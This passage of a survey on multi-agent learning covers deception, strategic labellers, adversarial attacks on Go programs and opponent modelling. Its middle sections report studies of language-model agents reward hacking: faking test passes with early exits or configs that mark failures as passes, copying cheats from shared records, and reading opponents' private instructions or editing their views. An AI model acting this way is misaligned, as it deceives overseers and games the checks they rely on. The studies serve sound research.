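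A sender that reasons one level deeper can simulate all this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the selfish types would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that it faces the random type. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because it believes the offers are random, which would make every sequence equally likely, including a long run of tiny offers. Alon and colleagues found that the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's own threshold.

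This exploitation differs from extortion because the receiver would stop accepting if it knew the truth, whereas a learner facing extortion can know exactly what the other player is doing and still find it best to comply.

### Noticing the mismatch

Like the hypothesis test of Albrecht and colleagues, the ℵ-IPOMDP checks whether the other player's behaviour would be normal for each type on the list, without inferring what the deeper player is thinking.

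One check concerns the pattern of moves. If a type always acts with the same probabilities, the agent compares the observed frequency $\hat F(a)$ of each action with its predicted probability $F(a)$, and requires

$$|\hat F(a) - F(a)| \le \delta\, F(a)$$

where $\delta$ sets the tolerance. The tolerance has to depend on the round, because even an honest player's frequencies are far from their expected values early on. For types that react to earlier moves, the agent simulates many sequences of play and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. It then compares how well the real sequence compresses. A sender who repeats the same small offer produces a sequence that compresses too well to be random.

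The other check has the agent simulate how much reward it would have earned so far against each type and test whether its actual total falls within the usual range. Suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times, so the receiver collects 1.6 units. Against a truly random sender, the receiver would expect 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the shortfall is about four standard deviations.

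The agent permanently rules out any type that fails either check. When no types are left, it abandons its beliefs and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, the receiver then refuses every offer, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The receiver loses its own share too, but the sender can predict the refusals by simulating the receiver, so the threat mostly deters greedy offers without being carried out.

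In the simulations, deeper senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and pay enough to keep the receiver's total plausible. The gap between the two players' incomes narrowed. Under most settings, deception was no longer worthwhile for a sender that wanted to keep at least half of every unit, so it did not engage with the receiver at all.

Stricter checks can also cause false alarms. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and under the strictest ones the receiver often mistook a genuinely random sender for a deceiver, refused offers it should have accepted and earned less. Without a model of the deceiver, the agent can tune the checks only to avoid false alarms against the types it knows.

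The other test game is zero-sum. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, and only the row player knows which. The column player must infer the table from the row player's moves, so a row player who reasons more deeply can mislead it. Here the column player's fallback is a maximin strategy instead of a grim trigger. Alon and colleagues report similar results in both games, with less exploitation by the deeper player. They acknowledge that a deeper player can simulate the whole mechanism. The mechanism limits how much such a player can take, but doesn't make deception impossible.

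### Labellers with something to gain

People who compare recordings for a reward model can also give false answers. Nika and colleagues considered an attacker who rewrites part of the data. A labeller who wants the trained agents to behave in a particular way can corrupt the data through their own answers, without access to anyone else's.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers that could apply to a fleet of taxis. One labeller cares only about speed and the other only about quiet. A moderate driving style scores 1/2 for speed and 1/2 for quiet, while a faster style scores 3/4 for speed and 0 for quiet. If both labellers are honest, a method that maximises their total reward chooses the moderate style.

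Now suppose the first labeller answers as if it disliked quiet as much as it likes speed. The two labellers' views on quiet cancel out, leaving only speed. The method chooses the faster style, so the first labeller gets 3/4 and the second gets nothing. MAGPIE, which gives each agent its own teacher, also adds up separately learned rewards, so its teachers could probably gain by answering falsely too.

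A single dishonest labeller can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which all labellers but one strongly prefer option A. The remaining labeller gains slightly from option B, which also has a feature that no one values. By claiming to value that feature enormously, this labeller gets B chosen, and the group loses nearly all of its reward.

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by answering dishonestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ labellers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof treats the choice of policy as an election in which the labellers vote. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, with three or more possible winners, the only deterministic voting rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always follows the same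 voter's preference. The policy that this voter prefers may be worth almost nothing to the other labellers. The limit also applies to methods that choose a policy at random.

The limit applies when nothing is assumed about which policies are available. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the designer can adjust each feature of the agent's behaviour independently, so that making the taxis quieter, for example, doesn't restrict how fast they can go. Their method estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature and takes the median of these weights instead of their sum.

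Suppose three labellers give engine noise weights of −1, −0.5 and 2. The median is −0.5, so the taxis should be quiet. If the third labeller, who likes noise, claims a weight of 200, the average rises from 0.17 to 66 but the median stays at −0.5. Claiming a weight below −0.5 would push the median further from what that labeller wants.

In the same example, using the median sacrifices some total reward. The average of the honest labels is slightly positive, so noisy taxis would have produced more reward overall. The median doesn't depend on how strongly the third labeller feels, which is why exaggerating doesn't help.

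In practice the method has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, and an estimation error can put a median on the wrong side of zero. The method allows for this by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. A labeller may still gain slightly from lying, but the gain is at most of the order of

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and $\kappa_i$ is small if labeller $i$'s comparisons cover every policy the method might choose. Data about good policies isn't enough, because a liar could steer the method towards a bad one.

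If the labellers are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$. The second term also depends on how well the data covers the best policy. More labellers reduce the first term, because the median of a large group is usually close to its average, but they increase the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The guarantee also requires rewards to be weighted sums of known features, and the independence assumption will often fail, since a real taxi, for example, may be unable to go faster without making more noise.

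### Attacking a policy that has stopped learning

Attacking a fixed policy is simpler than attacking one that is still learning, because the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a way to beat it. Timbers and colleagues did this to estimate exploitability.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers to beat simulated robots that had learned by self-play to compete in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The attackers trained for less than 3% as many time steps as their victims had, and they won reliably without becoming good at the games. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the attacking blocker fell down and moved its limbs in strange ways, and the runner often toppled over without any contact.

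To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the victims. The victims then did worse against normal opponents but much better against the attackers. An attacker that won through strength or skill should have found a blind opponent easier to beat, so this is strong evidence that the attackers won through what they made the victims see. The activity inside the victims' networks also differed substantially between attackers and normal opponents. The attacks succeeded more often when the victim observed more details of its opponent's body, which gave the attacker more ways to produce an unfamiliar input.

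Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against its attacker, and it learned to resist that attacker. But when they repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new attacker that beat it.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

These robots were far from perfect players, so stronger players might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Their attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

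The attacker wins by drawing KataGo into serious blunders, not by being a strong Go player in the usual sense. In the most effective attack, KataGo ends up with a large ring-shaped group of stones, which it treats as safe until it can no longer save them. A human expert learned this "cyclic" attack and used it to beat strong programs without computer help. The attack also worked to some extent against other leading Go programs that the attacker had not trained against.

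More search helped KataGo only partly. The attacker still won about 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. The search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network evaluates the ring incorrectly in most of them.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They considered Go a favourable case because the programs are strong on average and playing the game already trains them to face an opponent. For the first defence, KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the cyclic attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a victim and an attacker against each other in nine alternating rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches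 of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples | 91% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained to beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic one. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular versions of the trap rather than to judge ring-shaped groups in general. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the original network's focus on small patches wasn't the main cause of the weakness.

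Li and Huang's hedging agent calculates worst-case loss in a small poker game, but Go is much too large for this calculation. The practical way to test a defended Go program is to train another attacker against it. Even if that attacker fails, a better one might succeed.

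## When groups of agents exploit errors in a reward

Training pushes an agent towards whatever scores well, whether or not the designer would approve, so the agent can learn to exploit errors in its reward much as the Go attackers exploited errors in KataGo's policy. Several agents might do more damage with a faulty reward than one would, because their actions add up and one agent's exploit can spread to the rest. Most of the evidence comes from language models that write code, where the reward is a set of tests rather than a learned reward model.

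### A formal definition

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, build on a definition that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected value of policy $\pi$ under the proxy, which is the reward used in training, and $J^*(\pi)$ its expected value under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when such a reversal affects the policy that training aims for. Any policy $\pi_f$ that is best by the proxy is then worse by the true reward than some alternative $\pi$:

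$$J(\pi_f) > J(\pi), \qquad J^*(\pi_f) < J^*(\pi)$$

For a team, $\pi$ stands for all the agents' policies together.

### Hacking a sum of good rewards

Li and colleagues show that a proxy can be hackable even if it is the sum of two rewards that each measure something useful. Suppose a designer wants a language model's answers to be correct and, less importantly, short. The model can aim for either. In the table, the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, while the proxy adds the two with equal weight.

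| The model aims to be | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Correct | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

Training on the proxy favours brevity because short responses are easier to produce than correct ones. Li and colleagues analysed GRPO, a common training method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They prove that, in an idealised version of GRPO, training on this proxy always ends with the model optimising for short responses, even if it starts out mostly optimising for correct ones.

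They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correctness, it solved 63.4% of new problems in at least one of four attempts. When they added an equal reward for answers under 200 tokens, it solved 22.0%, and its answers shrank to bare guesses of about nine tokens. In a programming test that rewarded very fast programs, a smaller model learned to write programs that exited immediately, and it solved none of the new problems.

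Giving brevity a smaller weight didn't reliably help. GRPO divides the differences between responses' rewards by their spread. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, so length counts in full however small its weight.

Their defence pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. If $R_P$ and $R_A$ are 1 for a correct and a short answer and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

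$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an answer earns 1 if it is correct and short, 0.5 if it is correct but long, and nothing if it is wrong. In the example, aiming for short answers now earns 0.10 on average, and aiming for correct answers earns about 0.51. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 58.1% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

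Li and colleagues choose which reward to prioritise by training the model briefly on each one alone and picking the one that changes its behaviour least, since a reward with an easy shortcut tends to change behaviour a lot. This method picked correctness in every test, but they caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the designer wants. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a fixed weighted sum steers training towards whichever rewards are easiest to earn.

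These experiments trained one model at a time, but teams of agents often train on summed rewards too. MAGPIE, for example, learns a separate reward for each agent and adds them up, so training could favour the agent whose reward is easiest to raise. The defence would be hard to apply there because it needs one reward that clearly matters most.

### An early list of group failures

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the ways in which interacting agents can make a faulty metric worse. The most relevant is accidental steering, where agents that mean no harm together push a system into conditions that none of them anticipated. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent's score is its own output $x_i$, but the outcome everyone cares about is

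$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T \\ a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T \end{cases}$$

Suppose ten fishing fleets each catch 10 tonnes, with $a = 0$ and $T = 105$, so the outcome is 100. If one fleet raises its catch to 11 tonnes, the outcome improves to 101. If all ten do so, every fleet's score rises by a tenth, but the total passes the threshold and the outcome falls to −110. No fleet could have caused this alone or predicted it from its own catch.

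Manheim's other categories are coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals waste effort competing for resources, and three kinds of attack. An attacker can exploit flaws in another agent's model, feed that agent false or selected data, or take control of its reward or outputs. Manheim cites a real case of accidental steering in which two pricing programs on Amazon, using simple formulas, drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

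The list is based on toy models and anecdotes, and Manheim warned that larger groups might fail in more specific ways. Later experiments with language models found one such failure, in which agents copy a cheat from one another.

### Teams that share a record of their work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

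Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated (133 of 408). Vaid traced this increase mainly to a sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

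The shared record had a separate effect in later rounds, when agents could read their teammates' code and see whether it had passed. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from differences between the problems, since some probably made whole teams more likely to cheat. Vaid therefore also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Including one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

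An accepted cheat might lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by giving them a method to copy, and both seem to matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. But a rejected cheat that stays in the record still shows other agents how to pass. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

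Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the rate of cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. In smaller teams, warnings did not stop most agents from cheating once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted; 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

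Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Hacks that spread from a trained agent

Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so their cheating came from instructions and examples. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied hacks that an agent had learned in training. They gave small language models documents about how test software works, then trained the models by reinforcement learning to pass tests. The models learned to fake a pass, for example by ending the test program early with a success signal, or by adding a configuration file that reports failures as passes. Hu and colleagues counted a submission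 as a hack only if it contained such a trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check.

They then gave the hacking models' passing submissions to models without this training, as references for different tasks. With ten references from a Qwen model, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were hacks, compared with 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could revise its code, it went on to hack in 24.9% of cases. Hacks also spread through a shared memory of past submissions and test results, most strongly to Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B.

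A hack spreads more easily when honest solutions are rare. Suppose a small share $x_t$ of the passing submissions are hacks, and the next agent sees $k$ of these submissions. The chance that it sees a hack is about $kx_t$. If it then copies the hack successfully with probability $\theta$, and would otherwise solve the task honestly with probability $u$, the share of hacks at the next step is about

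$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x_t$$

With $k = 5$, $\theta = 0.1$ and $u = 0.4$, the share grows by 25% at each step. On easier tasks with $u = 0.8$, it shrinks by more than a third. The formula assumes that agents choose their references at random and never invent a hack themselves. In experiments on hard tasks, one kind of hack became more common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original hacking model had left. The code also gained more persuasive comments justifying the hack.

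Hacking can also gain influence in a group without other agents copying it. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model assign each task to one of four coders based on their past code, test results and costs. Several coordinators chose the hacking coder more often than they chose a normally trained version of the same model. In another experiment, one model combined the work of four coders into a final program. With some models, the hack remained in the final program when no honest submission had passed the tests, but almost never when one had.

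A separate reviewer blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so a faulty reward can also mislead the agents meant to guard against it.

### Reading an opponent's instructions

Agents that compete can gain by interfering with each other. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models in eight two-player games, including Battleships and haggling over a used car. The agent could browse files, one of which contained its opponent's private instructions. Anything it wrote in another file appeared in the opponent's view of the game. Each trial consisted of three games in a row.

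On average, agents read the instructions in 17.5% of trials and edited the opponent's view in 3.8%. Five of the models never did either, while GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of its trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the opponent's view in 31.4% of its trials, and the other 11 models averaged 1.3%. Such editing resembles Manheim's category of feeding another agent false data.

An agent that reads the file learns directly what it would otherwise have to infer with an opponent model. In a game about splitting two dollars, Gemini read that its opponent needed only 50 cents for the bus and decided to offer exactly that. Telling agents that their opponent was weak or highly capable had little effect on how often they hacked.

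The results don't show that having an opponent encourages hacking. Models exploited planted bugs in 34.8% of single-player trials, more often than they used either two-player hack, but the hacks are too different for a fair comparison. The instructions also didn't forbid opening other files, so some agents may have opened them just to explore.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

None of these group experiments used a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. The coding studies used tests, and Roth and colleagues used the rules of games. For single agents, researchers have directly measured the effects of optimising a learned reward too far. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews work showing that the gap between the learned and true rewards grows predictably. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the last.

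*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that hacking was more pronounced when the reward model had less data or noisier labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to favour responses containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for several agents that train together. The nearest work is probably *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language models to write, code, use tools and plan trips. Their method alternates between fitting a reward model and training the team on it, collecting new comparisons of the team's joint work in each round.

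The teams performed almost as well as teams trained on well-defined rewards, but results could vary widely when there were few comparisons or when the team was compared with very different agents. Regular new comparisons may therefore keep a learned reward usable on tasks like these. Testing whether groups exploit a learned reward more than single agents do would require training a team and a single agent on reward models of similar quality, then tracking the true reward as the learned one rises.

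A team may do worse because the number of joint actions multiplies with every agent added. A fixed number of comparisons then covers much less of what the team can do, which leaves more room for errors that training could exploit. The soup-making team studied by Zhang and colleagues scored zero when there was no penalty for actions that were rare in the data. This result is consistent with that explanation, but other faults in the learned reward could also explain it.

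## Whether better predictions lead to better play

A team can raise its score on a learned reward without getting better at its task. Similarly, an agent's predictions of others and its returns can each improve without the other. In Cao and colleagues' number game, for example, one change to the opponent model barely reduced the prediction error but greatly raised the win rate.

### From history to payoff

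Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separate the steps by which a prediction could help:

$$h_t \longrightarrow \hat q_t \longrightarrow a_t \longrightarrow r_t$$

The agent uses the history $h_t$ to form a forecast $\hat q_t$ of the other player's next move, then chooses a response $a_t$ and receives a payoff $r_t$. Each of these steps can fail even when the others work.

The test game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point if both players choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. If the hider chooses the first place 90% of the time and the seeker forecasts 55%, the forecast is badly wrong, but the seeker who acts on it still makes the better choice. If the true figure is 52% and the forecast is 48%, the forecast is nearly right, but the seeker makes the worse choice. That mistake lowers the seeker's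 average score by only 0.08 points a round. A forecasting error does harm only if it changes the response, and the harm depends on how much worse the new response is.

An agent can also choose the wrong reply to its own prediction. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, write down the opponent's next move, then its own best move, then its final choice. As hider, it named the right reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions, but as seeker it did so in only 394. Its final choice always matched the best move it had named, so the errors arose when it worked out the reply.

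Even the best response to a correctly predicted opponent may gain nothing. When an opponent plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random, every reply has an expected payoff of zero, so knowing the probabilities exactly doesn't help. When an opponent adapts, as in the experiments on shaping, a successful reply may work only until the opponent adjusts to it.

It is therefore hard to tell from a win rate which of an agent's abilities are working. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) argues that win rates combine the effects of pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck. In that study, a language model watches games of rock-paper-scissors instead of playing, and is scored only on its forecasts.

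### Predicting where a rival is heading

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) tested when predictions help by varying the conditions of one game. Two players race to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each food item is worth one point, which the players split if they arrive together. They can't see through walls or beyond a radius of either two or five squares. One map has five food items close together in the centre, and the other has seven scattered behind walls.

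A transformer reads the agent's recent observations and produces a heatmap, which gives each square a probability of being the opponent's destination. Nobody tells the agent where the opponent intends to go, so the training labels come from hindsight. If the opponent collects food at steps 6 and 14, the method labels steps 1 to 6 with the first item's location and steps 7 to 14 with the second's. Any later steps get the opponent's final position. The method then blurs each label around the destination $(x, y)$:

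$$G(i,j) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(i-x)^2 + (j-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A prediction one square off is therefore penalised less than one on the far side of the map. Early in training, $\sigma^2$ is 2 and a square next to the food counts 78% as much as the food's own square. By the end, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 and the adjacent square counts only 37% as much.

The Q-learning network receives the heatmap as an extra layer of the map. Petran and Edelkamp first trained the transformer on games between scripted players. Without this step, the Q-network learned to ignore the early, meaningless heatmaps and didn't start using them later. Their baseline was the same Q-network without the heatmap.

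Both agents trained against a forager that heads for the nearest food and gives up an item if it estimates that the agent is closer. In some runs, the agents updated an action's value using the next reward plus their own estimate of later rewards. In others, they used the next three rewards plus an estimate of the rest, which usually made learning easier.

The plain learner had failed runs in three of the four one-step configurations (two maps, each with two viewing distances). On the scattered map with the wider view, all three of its runs ended with less than half the points that equal players would get. The agent with the heatmap had no failed runs.

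The table shows how many more goals per game the heatmap agent collected than the plain learner on the scattered map. For the columns marked "blank", Petran and Edelkamp set the whole heatmap to zero after training. The one-step figures for the two-square view leave out a plain learner that had collapsed.

| Opponent | View | Three-step | Three-step, blank | One-step | One-step, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
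| Training forager | 2 squares | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Training forager | 5 squares | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| New forager | 2 squares | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| New forager | 5 squares | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 squares | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 squares | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

In the three-step runs, where both agents learned properly, the heatmap improved performance by 0.31 to 0.52 goals against a forager that neither agent had trained against. But the transformer had seen this kind of forager in its first stage of training, so the result shows that the agent's policy transfers to a new opponent but not whether the predictions do.

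The gain almost disappeared against the tracker, which sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the agent. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's destination is new information to the agent, whereas a tracker's destination depends on where the agent is going, which the agent already knows.

Blanking the heatmap eliminated the three-step gain in five of six cases, so these agents were using the predictions as they played. In the one-step runs, much of the gain remained, even against the tracker. The heatmap seems to have helped those runs mainly by making training more stable, and the trained agent could do without much of the information. But the plain learner had no access to past observations, so some other summary of the history might have stabilised training just as well. Blanking also gives the network an input that never occurred in training, which may account for part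 of the drop.

Predictions helped less when the agent had other ways to do well. On the crowded map, an agent that loses a race has more food nearby, and the gain from predictions was at most 0.23 goals wherever the plain learner trained successfully. Petran and Edelkamp also gave both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were. On the scattered map with the wider view, this cut the gain against the training forager from 0.96 goals to 0.04, partly because the agent with the heatmap got worse. With the narrower view, the gain fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

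Each configuration had only three runs, and some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The gain of 0.31, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.31. All the opponents followed fixed scripts.

### Language models playing hide-and-seek

Petran and Edelkamp could compare the heatmap with where the opponent went, but not with what it believed. Xie and colleagues used simulated opponents whose beliefs and move probabilities they could read off exactly. The simplest opponent learns how often the player picks each hiding place. More advanced ones assume the player is also learning about them. Others follow simple rules, such as repeating a winning move and switching after a loss. In the main tests of live play, a language model played 20 matches of 50 rounds against each opponent.

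Xie and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-7B's play by fine-tuning it on recorded games to choose the move that would have won each round. Against the most advanced opponent in the training set, the seeker went from losing an average of 13.5 points a match to winning 2.3, and the hider's average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Another version, also trained to write down the opponent's strategy and next move, improved in both roles too.

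That second version still couldn't report the opponent's probabilities accurately. The table shows its mean squared errors on six recorded matches of ten rounds.

| Quantity reported | Fine-tuned model | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the opponent's next move | 0.131 | 0.052 |
| Opponent's belief about the player | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The payoff gains therefore didn't depend on accurate reports of this kind. But fine-tuning never taught the model to give probabilities, and the questions had a different format from the game, so the model may have used information it couldn't report.

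Training can also produce a model that acts consistently on poor forecasts. In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for accurate forecasts and for acting consistently with them. After training, its stated forecast, best reply and final move agreed more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts were worse than always answering 50%, and it lost an average of 4.37 points a match.

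To find out where prediction fails, Xie and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B only to forecast, giving it the history of play and a description of the opponent's type and settings. Its mean squared error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it, or typical errors of about 11 and 23 percentage points. They then trained the model further, leaving the description out of half the examples. This made its error without a description 32% lower than the same amount of further training with the description always included. Forecasts improved for the two more advanced kinds of opponent but got worse for the simplest learner.

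GPT-5.4, a much larger model, was also better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. Its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%. When Xie and colleagues supplied the correct beliefs, it chose the best response in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7% with its own estimates. It made worse choices when given beliefs from other matches than when given the correct ones, so it was responding to their values and not just to being given a number.

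This test covered only 54 decisions from six recorded matches, and it measured the quality of GPT-5.4's choices, not its payoff in live play. Acting on a correct belief would also take only a simple rule, since a seeker will usually go where it expects the hider to be. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponents' exact learning rules, and it calculated 52 of 54 move probabilities to within 0.001. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be working out what kind of opponent it faces from the moves.

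Asking a model to predict before it moves doesn't reliably help. Predicting first raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points a match against the most advanced of the three learning opponents, but had no clear effect when GPT-5.4 was the seeker. When Qwen2.5-32B played the opponent that repeats winning moves, predicting first lowered its score by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. The Qwen comparison combines older runs with different prompts, so the prediction step may not explain the whole drop.

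### Cooking with people

The opponents in both studies were programs. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, asked whether a model of human behaviour helps an agent work with real people. They built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a reward for each soup they deliver.

They argued that wrong predictions are more dangerous in cooperation than in competition. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does at least as well as expected if the opponent makes mistakes. In one of their examples, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that counts on a perfect partner may choose a plan that fails if the partner does something else. In their cooperative example, it expects 8 points and gets 1.

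Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network on half of each set to copy the players' moves. They then trained an agent to cook alongside this network, and other agents by self-play or in a small population of agents that played one another.

Sixty people each cooked with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model earned more reward than either of the other two in three kitchens, and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Self-play agents often stuck to one way of doing things. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one.

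Carroll and colleagues removed 41 recordings, mostly of people who got in the agent's way or just watched it. With these included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.06$), but the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant.

Better predictions tended to go with better play. The human model predicted people's moves much better than the self-play agents did, and the model was poor in the two kitchens where it brought no clear advantage. But a planning program that searched for the best reply to the human model did badly in simulation. When its partner was a second model, trained on the other half of the recordings, the two often got stuck repeating the same moves until the game ended. This happened because both always chose the move they rated most likely or best. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner.

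### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A model of human play behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it might help simply by exposing the learning agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety matters a lot.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a final agent to cook with all 96 copies. They called this method Fictitious Co-Play. The 32 agents had developed different habits, and their earlier copies served as less skilled partners.

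In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more soup than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of human play. People also preferred it. As in 2019, the agent trained with the human model beat the one trained by self-play. When paired with a simulated human, the final agent averaged 10.6 deliveries if its training had included the early copies and 4.7 if it had not.

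The human model learned from half of just five recorded games in each kitchen, so this result doesn't show that human data is useless. The agent may also still have needed to predict its partner. Its network had a memory, so it could learn to recognise different kinds of partner and adjust to them without being trained to make predictions.

The partners also have to differ in the right ways. All of Strouse and colleagues' agents pursued the same reward, and they warned that the method might fail if people approach a task differently. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. In tests with simulated cooks, *PopGen* (2026) found that Fictitious Co-Play and self-play agents specialised in plating and did very little when their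 partner was already doing it.

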